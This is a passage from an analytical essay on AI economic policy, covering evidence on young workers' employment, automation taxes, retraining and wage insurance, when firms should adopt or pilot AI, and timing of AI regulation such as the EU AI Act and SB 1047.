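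Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the gap has more than one possible cause. In their main sample, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference shrinks to 15 points when they adjust for remote work, and to 9 when they adjust instead for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation. When they adjust for both and for interest rates, it is 8 points and no longer statistically significant. Adjusting for education may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to their first job. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 2 points in national survey data, compared with 13 in the payroll records.

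Their best evidence that AI is responsible is that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after the pandemic boom in these occupations had unwound. The gap also appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. In occupations where people use it to help with their own work, employment of young people is flat or rising.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect of AI on unemployment in the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates was seeking work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking didn't change this. They found some sign that unemployment was higher where remote work was more available.

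This doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll study. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop counts as employed, just not in an exposed occupation. If AI is diverting young people into other work, the harm will show up in their pay and careers before it shows up in unemployment. Fairlie and Wu also used a survey with small samples of young workers, so they could have missed a modest change.

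The newest figures are also inconclusive. Employers blamed AI for 1,265 announced job cuts in October 2026 and 20,992 in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs Against 319,000 Data Centre Construction Jobs* (2026). The technology can't have changed that much in a month, so these counts probably depend a good deal on which large firms announce cuts and how they explain them. US employment fell by 6,000 in November, with unemployment at 4%.

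IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9% of American workers over ten years. Ordinary turnover would absorb most of those losses if they were spread evenly across occupations, but they are more likely to be concentrated in some. The bank also warns that a recession could bring many of the losses forward, as downturns did in earlier periods of automation.

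### Whether to slow automation for a time

Acemoglu and Lensman would slow the adoption of a technology that might turn out to be dangerous. In two other models, there are reasons to slow automation even when everyone knows it will make society richer.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, start from the fact that people who lose their jobs often can't borrow against their future earnings. Their income falls at once and recovers only as they retrain or find other work, so extra money in the first few years is worth much more to them than the same amount later. A firm deciding whether to automate discounts its future profits at the ordinary interest rate and ignores that automating pushes down wages just when displaced workers are shortest of money. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that firms automate too quickly, even if the government cares only about efficiency, not inequality.

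The recommended tax on investment in automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, half of the automation would take 22 years to happen instead of 16. Workers in the automated occupations would gain the equivalent of 0.8% of their consumption, while other workers would lose 0.19% and new generations would lose 0.08%. Society would gain 0.2% overall.

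Lehr and Restrepo make a similar recommendation, based on how a tax on machines affects wages. In their model, a machine can do the same work as a person, so nobody will pay the person more than the machine costs. A 10% tax on the machine therefore keeps the wage 10% higher while people look for other work. As they leave, fewer people benefit from the tax, so the government phases it out. For routine jobs in the US, Lehr and Restrepo would have set the tax at 7.5–10% between 1985 and 1995, then lowered it gradually. They estimate that this would have eliminated the loss to the affected workers.

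Lehr and Restrepo's model doesn't support slowing the technology itself. A small tax costs society little, because the machines it discourages are barely better than the workers they would replace. But slower technical progress makes every machine worse, including the very useful ones. For both automation and Chinese imports, they find no gain from slower progress, even when the government has no tax in place. People may want to slow AI research for safety reasons, but these job losses are not an additional reason to do so.

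Colombia cut its tariffs sharply over two years from 1990. Lehr and Restrepo use the model to calculate that this pace would have been right if workers could leave the affected industries at 20% a year, but they estimate the actual rate at 3%.

Neither set of tax rates applies directly to AI, since both models are based on what happened to American routine jobs over several decades. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the tax should be higher when workers' consumption falls further, so it should be higher if disruption is faster, all else being equal. The tax would also need to come early, because most of the benefit arrives in the first decade, and a government that waits for mass layoffs before drafting the law will miss part of it.

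A tax on AI is also harder to target than a tax on robots. The same language model subscription may replace a junior employee's work in one office and make an employee more productive in another. A flat tax on subscriptions would discourage both uses. If remote work is the main reason firms have stopped hiring juniors, the tax would do little to help them.

The models also represent people who already have jobs better than those who don't. Lehr and Restrepo's basic model has a fixed set of households, so it leaves out anyone who hasn't yet started work. A tax that lets an occupation shrink through retirement protects existing workers, but young people may still find that nobody is hiring. The tax does give young people time to choose another career, and it leaves existing workers with some bargaining power in the meantime.

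### Retraining, and for which jobs

Workers who retrain while still employed keep an income and can leave before many others are looking for work. But most people who retrain early would have kept their jobs anyway.

Suppose a course costs half a year's pay and cuts the loss from a layoff from 1.4 years' pay to 0.7. Training workers before any layoffs is worthwhile only if each worker's chance of being laid off is above 71%. In the occupation of 100,000, that chance is 6.5% on the slow path and 32% on the fast one. Both are below 71%, so it would be cheaper to wait and train only the people who lose their jobs, unless late training works much less well.

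Even this assumes that the new job will last. If there is a 50% chance that AI will take it too, the course isn't worth its price even for someone already out of work. The main weakness of retraining as a response to AI is that nobody knows which jobs to train people for. In 2015 the White House launched TechHire, an initiative to move people quickly into technology jobs, partly through short coding courses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since examined the decline in young people's employment in occupations including software development.

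Retraining had a mixed record before AI. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson and colleagues, 2017) reports on a large American trial in which local job centres randomly assigned people to different levels of help. One-to-one help from staff raised earnings, but adding money for training had no clear benefit within 30 months. Many people who weren't offered the money found training elsewhere, which made any benefit harder to detect. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) reviewed more than 200 studies of employment programmes and found that average effects were close to zero in the short run but more positive after two or three years.

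Evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for people who lost jobs to imports, disagree. One published in 2012 found that participants still earned less than similar workers in the fourth year. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) compared workers whose applications went to stricter officials with workers whose applications went to more lenient ones. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, though the yearly advantage had faded by the end. Hyman's method is more convincing because acceptance depended largely on chance, whereas people who choose to enrol may already have worse prospects than those who don't.

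The most successful programmes train people to meet particular employers' needs. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials in which earnings rose by 14% to 39% in the year after training. The programmes screened their applicants carefully and mostly served people on low incomes, so the results may not apply to a 50-year-old accountant. Several taught IT skills, which employers may want less in future.

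Evidence on the workers AI is likely to affect is a little more encouraging. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) used records of 1.6 million training spells in American public programmes. Workers from highly exposed occupations gained from training, though about 25% less than others. Those who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. The gains came mostly from recent years when employers were short of staff, so they might disappear in a downturn, when workers would need them most.

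Some people also need retraining much more than others. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, rated occupations by how easily their workers could manage a job change. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average ability to adapt. Another 6.1 million, many of them clerks and administrators, were in occupations with low ability to adapt. A government that wants to spend early could start with these 6.1 million.

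### Support that doesn't require a forecast

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. Under the American trade programme, a worker over 50 who went from $40,000 a year to $30,000 could receive half the difference, or $5,000 a year, for two years. The worker chose the new job and the payment depended on its wage, so nobody had to predict which occupations would grow.

In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared workers on either side of the programme's age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the researchers estimate that the programme paid for itself. An earlier Canadian trial offered to cover 75% of displaced workers' lost earnings for up to two years, but this had little effect on how soon they found work. The payments still helped those who received them, but wage insurance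 may not pay for itself everywhere.

The trade programme required evidence that people had lost their jobs to foreign competition, and it stopped taking new applications in 2022. An AI programme with the same rule would be hard to run, since even Goldman Sachs had to guess whom AI had displaced. Covering job loss from any cause would avoid that problem. It would cost more but would still be useful if AI displaced few people.

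Unemployment benefits also work without a forecast, and they directly address the problem in Beraja and Zorzi's model. If the government could give displaced workers enough money to get through the first years, there would be no efficiency reason to slow automation. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 per automated worker to help as much as their tax. For the 15 million people Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace, that comes to $300 billion, or $30 billion a year for a decade. The total is only a rough guide, because the workers in the model lost routine jobs over a much longer period.

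Governments can leave most of this spending until people lose their jobs, but they have to prepare in advance to pay it. When unemployment soared in 2020, many American states had computer systems too old to calculate a supplement based on each person's former wage. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week for everyone, so many recipients received more than they had earned at work. Replacing those systems earlier would have helped in any recession. The Centre for Future Generations' *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe* recommends testing such systems against a scenario in which half of knowledge work becomes automatable within three to five years. The test would show whether benefits and training could handle simultaneous layoffs in finance, administration and professional services.

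Wage insurance does nothing for young people who have never had a job, and American unemployment benefits usually require a work history. If reduced hiring remains the main effect of AI, governments will need something else for new entrants. After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's Future Jobs Fund paid employers to give unemployed young people six-month jobs. The government announced it in April 2009, and the first jobs began that October. A later government evaluation found that participants were more likely than similar young people to be in unsubsidised work two years after starting. A scheme like this can wait for clearer evidence because it takes only months to set up. However, many of the British jobs were in councils and charities, and a subsidy for AI-exposed professions would have to persuade firms to train juniors whose work a language model can already do.

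## Whether firms should adopt now or wait for better systems

How quickly AI displaces workers depends partly on when their employers adopt it. A firm that can buy later should wait as long as the cost of adoption falls in a year by more than the benefit the firm gives up by waiting that year.

Suppose adoption costs 100 today, that cost falls by 30% a year, and the firm would gain 20 a year from using the system.

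| When the firm adopts | Cost of adoption | Benefits missed | Total | Fall in cost over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| After 1 year | 70 | 20 | 90 | 21 |
| After 2 years | 49 | 40 | 89 | 14.7 |
| After 3 years | 34.3 | 60 | 94.3 | 10.3 |

The cost of adopting falls by 30 in the first year and 21 in the second. Both are more than the 20 the firm gives up by waiting a year, so it waits. In the third year the cost would fall by only 14.7, so the firm adopts after two years. It ends up 11 better off than if it had adopted immediately, and interest rates of up to 10% don't change when it adopts.

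Almost all of the 11 comes from the first year of waiting, and the second adds only 1. If the benefit were 22 a year instead of 20, the firm should adopt after one year. Managers rarely know the benefit that precisely. In McKinsey's 2025 survey of companies, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but a year later only 14% reported that it had (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*).

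### Which costs are falling

The price of running a model has fallen much faster than 30% a year. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of running models that match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a common test of general knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024.

A firm pays to run a model every month, so if it adopts now, it will still pay next year's lower price next year. A falling running price is a reason to wait only if this year's running costs exceed this year's benefits, or if the firm would have to sign a long contract at today's price.

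Falling token prices haven't lowered companies' AI bills, either. Tinkoff's co-author Michael Chui says companies' use of tokens has grown faster than the price has fallen, and about a fifth of the survey's respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set no limit on their AI use. Monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Output per developer rose about 1.7-fold over the same period, so spending per unit of output rose more than tenfold.

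To reorganise its work, a firm has to redesign jobs, sort out its data, train staff and decide who checks the results. Most of the cost is people's time, which doesn't get cheaper when models do. Suppose 60 of the 100 in the example goes on reorganisation and the other 40 falls by 30% a year. Waiting a year then saves 12 and loses 20, so the firm should adopt now. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting makes sense only if more than two thirds of the cost falls at that rate.

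### Piloting before committing

A firm can also start with a small trial. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models this choice mathematically. The model is purely theoretical, and Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI and business software.

In the model, the value a firm gets from AI in each period is the product of the work's importance, the firm's ability to use AI, and the AI's quality. The firm makes its first decision without knowing how good AI will be in the next period. If it deploys now, it pays the full cost and starts to benefit at once, but a system built around today's models benefits only partly from later improvements. If it waits, it pays nothing now, sees how much AI has improved, and deploys only if that is profitable. If it runs a pilot, it pays a small amount and gets no immediate benefit, but it becomes better at using AI before it decides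 in the next period whether to deploy.

Tewari illustrates this with a deployment cost of 2, a pilot cost of 0.12, and a firm whose ability is 0.8. Without a pilot, AI would have to become 2.5 times as good as it is today before a later deployment covered its cost. A pilot raises the firm's ability to 1.2, which lowers that to 1.67 times.

The values of the three choices, with today's AI quality set at 1, are:

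| Expected AI quality next period | Share of improvement captured | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

The share of the improvement that a firm captures depends on how it builds its system. A firm that can swap AI models without rebuilding everything around them captures most of the improvement. Under Tewari's formula, deploying immediately is best if the system captures at least 66% of the improvement when the expected quality is 1.4, 48% when it is 1.8, and 73% when it is 2.4. Moderate progress favours deploying an upgradable system, but rapid progress adds even more to the value of the pilot, so it can be a reason to commit later.

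Uncertainty also favours the pilot, because a firm that has only run a trial can still decide not to deploy. If AI quality were certain to be 1.8, the pilot would be worth about 0.03 instead of 0.117. The value of deployment would not change, because the firm has already paid for it however good AI turns out to be.

Tewari chose these numbers to show the different outcomes, and the case for piloting is sensitive to his assumption that a pilot raises the firm's ability by 0.4 and full deployment by only 0.2. He accepts that firms may learn more from deployment. For the firm that expects a quality of 1.8 and would capture 20% of the improvement, if both raised its ability by 0.2, the pilot would be worth −0.045 and the firm should wait. If both raised it by 0.4, deploying now would be worth 0.122, slightly more than the pilot.

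Piloting is also a poor choice when AI is improving slowly, because the firm may never use what it learns, or when deployment would already be very profitable. A pilot is worth little if it produces an impressive demonstration but teaches the firm nothing it can use with the next model. Tewari recommends using trials to answer questions that will still matter with later models, such as how to measure output quality and which exceptions need human judgement. He also recommends that the firm decide in advance what result would make it deploy or give up, much as Adner and Levinthal advised.

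The model leaves out some things that could change the answer. In the model, deployment costs the same in both periods, which omits the saving that made waiting attractive in the first example. Systems that are easy to upgrade also cost no more than others, which makes immediate deployment look better than it is. The model has only two periods, whereas a real firm that pilots this year's AI will face the same question again next year.

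### The dip after adoption

Both calculations assume that a firm benefits as soon as it deploys, but many firms do worse at first. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain part of this as a measurement problem. Suppose ten of a firm's hundred employees spend a year redesigning its work around a new technology. The firm produces about 10% less, so its measured productivity falls, even though those ten people have built something valuable. When the new processes pay off, the statistics overstate the improvement because the earlier investment was left out. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, like a letter J. After adjusting for such investments in computer hardware and software, the economists estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed.

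Some of the dip in productivity is real. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used detailed Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 and found that American factories became less productive at first when they adopted AI. They attribute this to adjustment costs as well as mismeasurement. The factories accumulated half-finished goods, bought robots and cut staff. An earlier Census Bureau version of the paper also reported lower short-run profits. McElheran told MIT Sloan that the changes AI requires cause friction, particularly in established firms.

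The early adopters that got through the initial losses later grew faster on average. This is the most direct comparison of early and late adopters available for AI, but it leaves out the firms that didn't get through those losses, which makes early adoption look safer than it was. A firm deciding whether to adopt can't know which group it will end up in. The data also end in 2021, before language models were in wide use.

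Waiting helps if better tools or other firms' experience will make the dip that follows adoption shallower. If the dip will be the same whenever the firm adopts, waiting only postpones it. A firm that expects to need working AI by a certain date has to count the dip as part of its lead time and start earlier.

### How many firms have adopted, and what they gained

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. The US Census Bureau surveys a large sample of firms every two weeks for its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The share using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. The bureau later broadened the question to cover any business function, which raised the share sharply, so the older and newer figures are not directly comparable. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.8% of manufacturing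 plants already used some form of AI in 2021, though few used it intensively.

In McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, by contrast, nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. More than a third of respondents worked for organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, whereas most firms in the Census survey are small. Among large organisations in McKinsey's survey, the share using AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) beyond the pilot stage rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while it stayed at about 22% among smaller ones.

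Profits have not kept up with this spread. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier, although 80% said it had made them personally more productive. These figures could reflect either a J-curve or a technology that many firms have bought but few can profit from. About 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit. Nearly three quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. Redesign may explain their success, though successful firms may also be better able to afford it. The published results don't divide firms by when they adopted AI, so they can't show whether early adopters did better.

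He and colleagues had much better data, but from only one company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) per engineer within a year. The average more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using it, relative to colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Two other methods give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. The company was an unusually favourable place for AI, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average. In code projects started before 2022, the estimated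 gain was 12% and not statistically significant.

The extra code also needed review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68% as the company shifted much of the work to automated review. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, but the reversal rate wouldn't reveal code that will be hard to maintain in five years.

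AI can help developers write much more code without a matching rise in the software people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, matching each one who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers using the newest tools saved 180% more batches of changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps did not.

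Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages such as review and release, where people still do much of the work. A firm that used the 180% figure in the waiting rule would therefore overestimate what it loses by waiting. The 30% figure is a better guide, though the study covers public projects, not the internal software most companies write.

### Whether users learn or the models improve

In a study by He and colleagues, developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and had roughly doubled after nine months. If the later gains came from practice, a firm that waits will start with a 12% gain when competitors that adopted earlier have nearly doubled their output. If they came from improvements in the models over those nine months, the firm can catch up quickly by buying the improved model.

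Their data can't separate these explanations, because developers gained experience in the same months that better models came out. When the researchers tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases.

Demirer and colleagues have some evidence that the models matter more than practice. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the gain in output declined and levelled off over several months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Steady learning would not produce that pattern. However, these developers had months of practice by then, which may have helped them take advantage of the new model.

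Neither study compares early and late starters directly. He and colleagues avoided comparing the output of adopters and non-adopters because early adopters were already far more productive before they used AI. A fair test would compare two similar groups using the same model in the same month, one with a year's experience and one with none. Until someone runs that test, I lean towards thinking an individual programmer can catch up fairly quickly, but a whole company probably can't because it also has to reorganise its reviews and releases.

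### When refusing becomes expensive

A firm that would prefer to wait may adopt now because its competitors might not wait. Suppose two firms face the costs in the first example, and a firm that adopts alone takes business worth 15 from the other. Waiting two years would save each firm 11. But each does better by adopting now, because it either gains 15 from a competitor that waits or avoids losing 15 to one that adopts. So both adopt now, and neither saves the 11. Their customers may still benefit, since they get better or cheaper products two years sooner.

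Tewari accounts for competition only by subtracting from the value of piloting and waiting. In his example with a quality of 1.8 and 20% captured, deploying now loses 0.098. The firm should still deploy if competition would reduce the value of piloting by more than 0.215 and the value of waiting by more than 0.112, because both would then lose more than deploying.

Workers often have even less choice. He and colleagues cite Shopify, which made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. But at the company they studied, output barely changed when the target was announced, and most of the gain came as individual developers used AI more. They also cite research suggesting that employers who raise expectations without giving people time to learn can undermine the gains they want.

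Employees can also push firms to adopt AI. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20% in early 2025, which suggests that some firms lost little by waiting. But when METR began a new experiment that August, many more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (METR, 2026). Their refusal probably made the measured benefit too low, and it also suggests that a firm without AI tools could struggle to hire such developers.

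A large customer can also force a firm to adopt a technology. In 2003 Walmart told its 100 largest suppliers to put radio tags on their pallets and cases by January 2005. Many suppliers paid for the tags while Walmart got most of the benefit, but those that refused risked losing their biggest customer. A company that buys legal or accounting services could similarly demand prices that only a firm using AI can offer.

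The pressure to adopt can also be weaker than it seems. If programmers write far more code but release only 30% more software, and most companies see no effect on profit, a competitor's announcement that it has adopted AI is weak evidence that it will win customers. A firm deciding whether it can wait should look for lost contracts or lower prices from rivals.

### Whether latecomers have caught up before

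Latecomers have often been able to buy a technology cheaply but have struggled to use it as well as the leaders. Countries with few landlines could go straight to mobile phones without paying for a copper network first. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) found that over the past two centuries, poor countries adopted newer technologies with shorter delays than older ones, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they used them widened.

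Companies had similar trouble with computers. In *Americans Do IT Better*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) found that American-owned firms operating in Europe got more out of information technology than other firms there, and linked this to how the American-owned firms managed people. Competitors could not acquire those management practices as easily as they could buy the same computers. There is also some evidence that adopting early can bring a lasting advantage. In *Rewards to Investors in Innovative Information Technology Applications*, Dos Santos and Peffers (1995) found that American banks that installed cash machines early gained market share, even though other banks could install them too.

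Catching up is easier when latecomers can watch others. In *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others* (1995), Foster and Rosenzweig found that Indian farmers adopting new high-yield seeds made more profit if they had experienced neighbours. Companies may learn less from one another because they have reasons to keep successful methods secret, though employees who change jobs take some of that knowledge with them.

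AI seems to spread quickly between countries. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the US, and that the US lead over other countries is modest and shrinking. Latecomers are therefore catching up in their use of AI, but not necessarily in what they gain from it.

An early start with an older technology doesn't always help with the next one. In McElheran and colleagues' study of adoption, plants with cloud computing and predictive software were more likely to use AI, but older on-site computer systems did not predict AI use. A firm that isn't ready to buy AI could meanwhile replace such systems and organize its records, which would help with whichever model it eventually chooses.

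## Making rules now, making them later, or building capacity first

A legislature that passes the wrong AI law needs a majority to change it, and the public has to live under that law until then, whereas a company that chooses the wrong AI system can replace it at its own expense. Waiting to legislate avoids some of these mistakes, but people may build products, jobs and habits around the technology in the meantime.

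### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal followed the pattern of product-safety law. It banned a few uses of AI and applied most of its requirements to "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Companies selling such systems would have to test them, keep records and make sure people could oversee them. The Commission's impact assessment estimated that meeting these requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system priced at €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or roughly 5% to 9% of the price in total.

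This approach depends on knowing what a system is for. The model behind ChatGPT can rank job applicants, write poems or explain chemistry, and the 2021 proposal had no rules for such general-purpose models. National governments added a provisional section on them in December 2022, and the European Parliament drafted stricter duties in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy then tried to replace binding duties with codes of conduct. The December 2023 compromise requires developers to document their general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models also have to assess serious risks, report incidents and guard against theft.

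The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties were to apply in stages. The chapter on general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The duties for high-risk AI were due on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028, the later one for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

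One explanation is that the EU legislated too early. Its lawmakers designed a system for single-purpose software and had to add general-purpose AI, the most important kind, halfway through. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, find a similar weakness. A regulator can update many of the Act's details, but the statute itself attaches the rules for general-purpose AI to models, not to the companies that make them, so developers often can't tell whether a modified model counts as a new one with a full set of duties.

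The other explanation is that the law was sound but the EU was slow to implement it. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the technical standards by April 2025, but those bodies were still working on them when the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025. Many member states also missed the deadline for appointing the authorities that would enforce the Act. The Omnibus changed the dates but left the list of high-risk uses largely intact, which suggests lawmakers did not think they had regulated the wrong things.

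The second explanation fits the high-risk duties better, because software that screens job applicants raises much the same problems in 2026 as it did in 2021. The first explanation fits general-purpose models, though the EU recovered fairly well there. Lawmakers wrote the chapter on these models last, but it took effect before the high-risk duties, partly because it left the details to a code of practice that experts drafted in under a year.

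The postponement also has drawbacks. Job applicants screened out by a faulty system will lack the Act's protection for at least another 16 months. Firms that prepared on time spent money sooner than they needed to, and other firms may conclude that ignoring the next deadline is safer.

More than six and a half years will have passed between the EU's proposal and the first high-risk duties. A legislature that started in December 2026 and moved at the same pace would reach that stage in mid-2033. If the EU had waited for ChatGPT's release before proposing anything, its draft would have been better, but the law would probably have come even later.

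### Early rules that missed their target

Winter and Bullock use the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as a warning about legislating early. Record companies feared digital tape recorders, which could make perfect copies of music. Congress required these recorders to block copies of copies and charged the makers of recorders and blank media a royalty. But the Act didn't cover ordinary computers, and people soon used those to copy music instead. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, also fell outside the Act because it took its music from a computer's hard drive.

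The Act did modest harm. It failed to control the copying that mattered, but it didn't stop anyone from developing computers or MP3 players. Winter and Bullock think overregulation of nuclear power was far more harmful, since coal and other fuels probably killed hundreds of thousands of people who would have lived longer with cheap nuclear energy. They also acknowledge that regulation succeeded with the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

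A California bill on AI safety, SB 1047, shows how quickly a definition can become outdated. The version that legislators passed in the summer of 2024, which the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, R1, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but the bill still would not have covered such a model, and legislators would have had to pass another bill to correct the threshold.

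Winter and Bullock would let a regulator write definitions like this one, because a regulator can revise them faster than a legislature can. An earlier version of SB 1047 gave a regulator that power. Legislators probably added the $100 million figure to reassure start-ups that the law would never apply to them, and a definition that a regulator can change next year can't give that reassurance.

### What waiting cost with leaded petrol

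Collingridge thought people could see some of the car's problems, including lead in petrol, only after the car had become hard to change. General Motors researchers discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. The next year, workers who made the additive began to die of lead poisoning. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while a government committee investigated, then resumed them in 1926 after the committee found no good grounds for a ban.

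At that point a ban would have affected one new additive. Over the next half century, carmakers designed engines that needed high-octane fuel, and refineries added lead to make it. When American regulators began to remove lead in the 1970s, refineries had to change their processes, petrol stations needed separate pumps, and drivers of older cars kept buying leaded fuel for years. The US banned leaded fuel for road vehicles in 1996.

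*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that lead from car exhaust lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 each. Late controls cut the average level of lead in Americans' blood by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, but they couldn't restore the IQ points that children had already lost.

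The example supports Collingridge's claim that changing course later is expensive, but gives less support to his claim that harms are hard to foresee early. Scientists warned in 1925 that exhaust fumes might slowly poison the public. The committee asked for more research, and scientists paid by the industry did most of it over the following decades. The government had decided to wait for evidence without arranging for anyone independent to collect it.

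### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly becoming able to regulate well. They call this radical optionality, and it rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
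2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to manage its risks and benefits.
3. A technology with such important civilian and military uses will need some government oversight.
4. Governments will take years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

The third assumption is meant to answer people who would leave AI to the market. Many of them think governments overregulated nuclear power stations, but hardly any want a free market in nuclear weapons. The fourth assumption makes the proposal urgent. It is roughly right for new legal powers but less so for testing, since Britain published its first test results about 13 months after announcing the taskforce that became its AI institute.

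Most of the measures Winter and Bullock propose would give governments more information. Companies would publish their safety policies and privately report sensitive details, such as test results and security arrangements, to a government office. The Biden administration proposed a similar reporting rule, which they say would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Officials dropped it after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on. Once reporting works, Winter and Bullock would add independent auditors to check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

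Governments would also protect employees who report serious dangers. Many whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, which leaves a large gap because so little of frontier AI is regulated. For example, a company that released, without warning anyone, a model as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview would probably have broken no law. California's SB 53 of 2025 protects people who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if managing such risks is part of their job. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover reports of specific and substantial dangers more widely.

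Winter and Bullock's remaining measures concern testing, security and staff. They would give CAISI, the US testing centre, a permanent legal basis and more money, since its British counterpart has roughly ten times its funding. They would write security standards for AI companies and make compliance a condition of federal contracts. They would also create a reserve of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency, because it can't match the salaries that AI companies pay.

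They say governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money" on such things. They think the stakes are high enough to justify even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. By the rule from the hospital example, a measure with a 5% chance of working has to prevent harm worth more than 20 times its cost when it works. A $50 million testing programme would need to prevent more than $1 billion of harm, which seems quite possible. But almost any proposal passes this test if the stakes are large enough, so the test doesn't help a government choose between proposals. Governments will have to choose, because they will run short of qualified people long before they run short of money.

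### Whether to stop the states from legislating

The US Congress can override state laws on a subject, a power called preemption. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. A later version of the provision shortened the period to five years and applied only to states that accepted certain federal broadband money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

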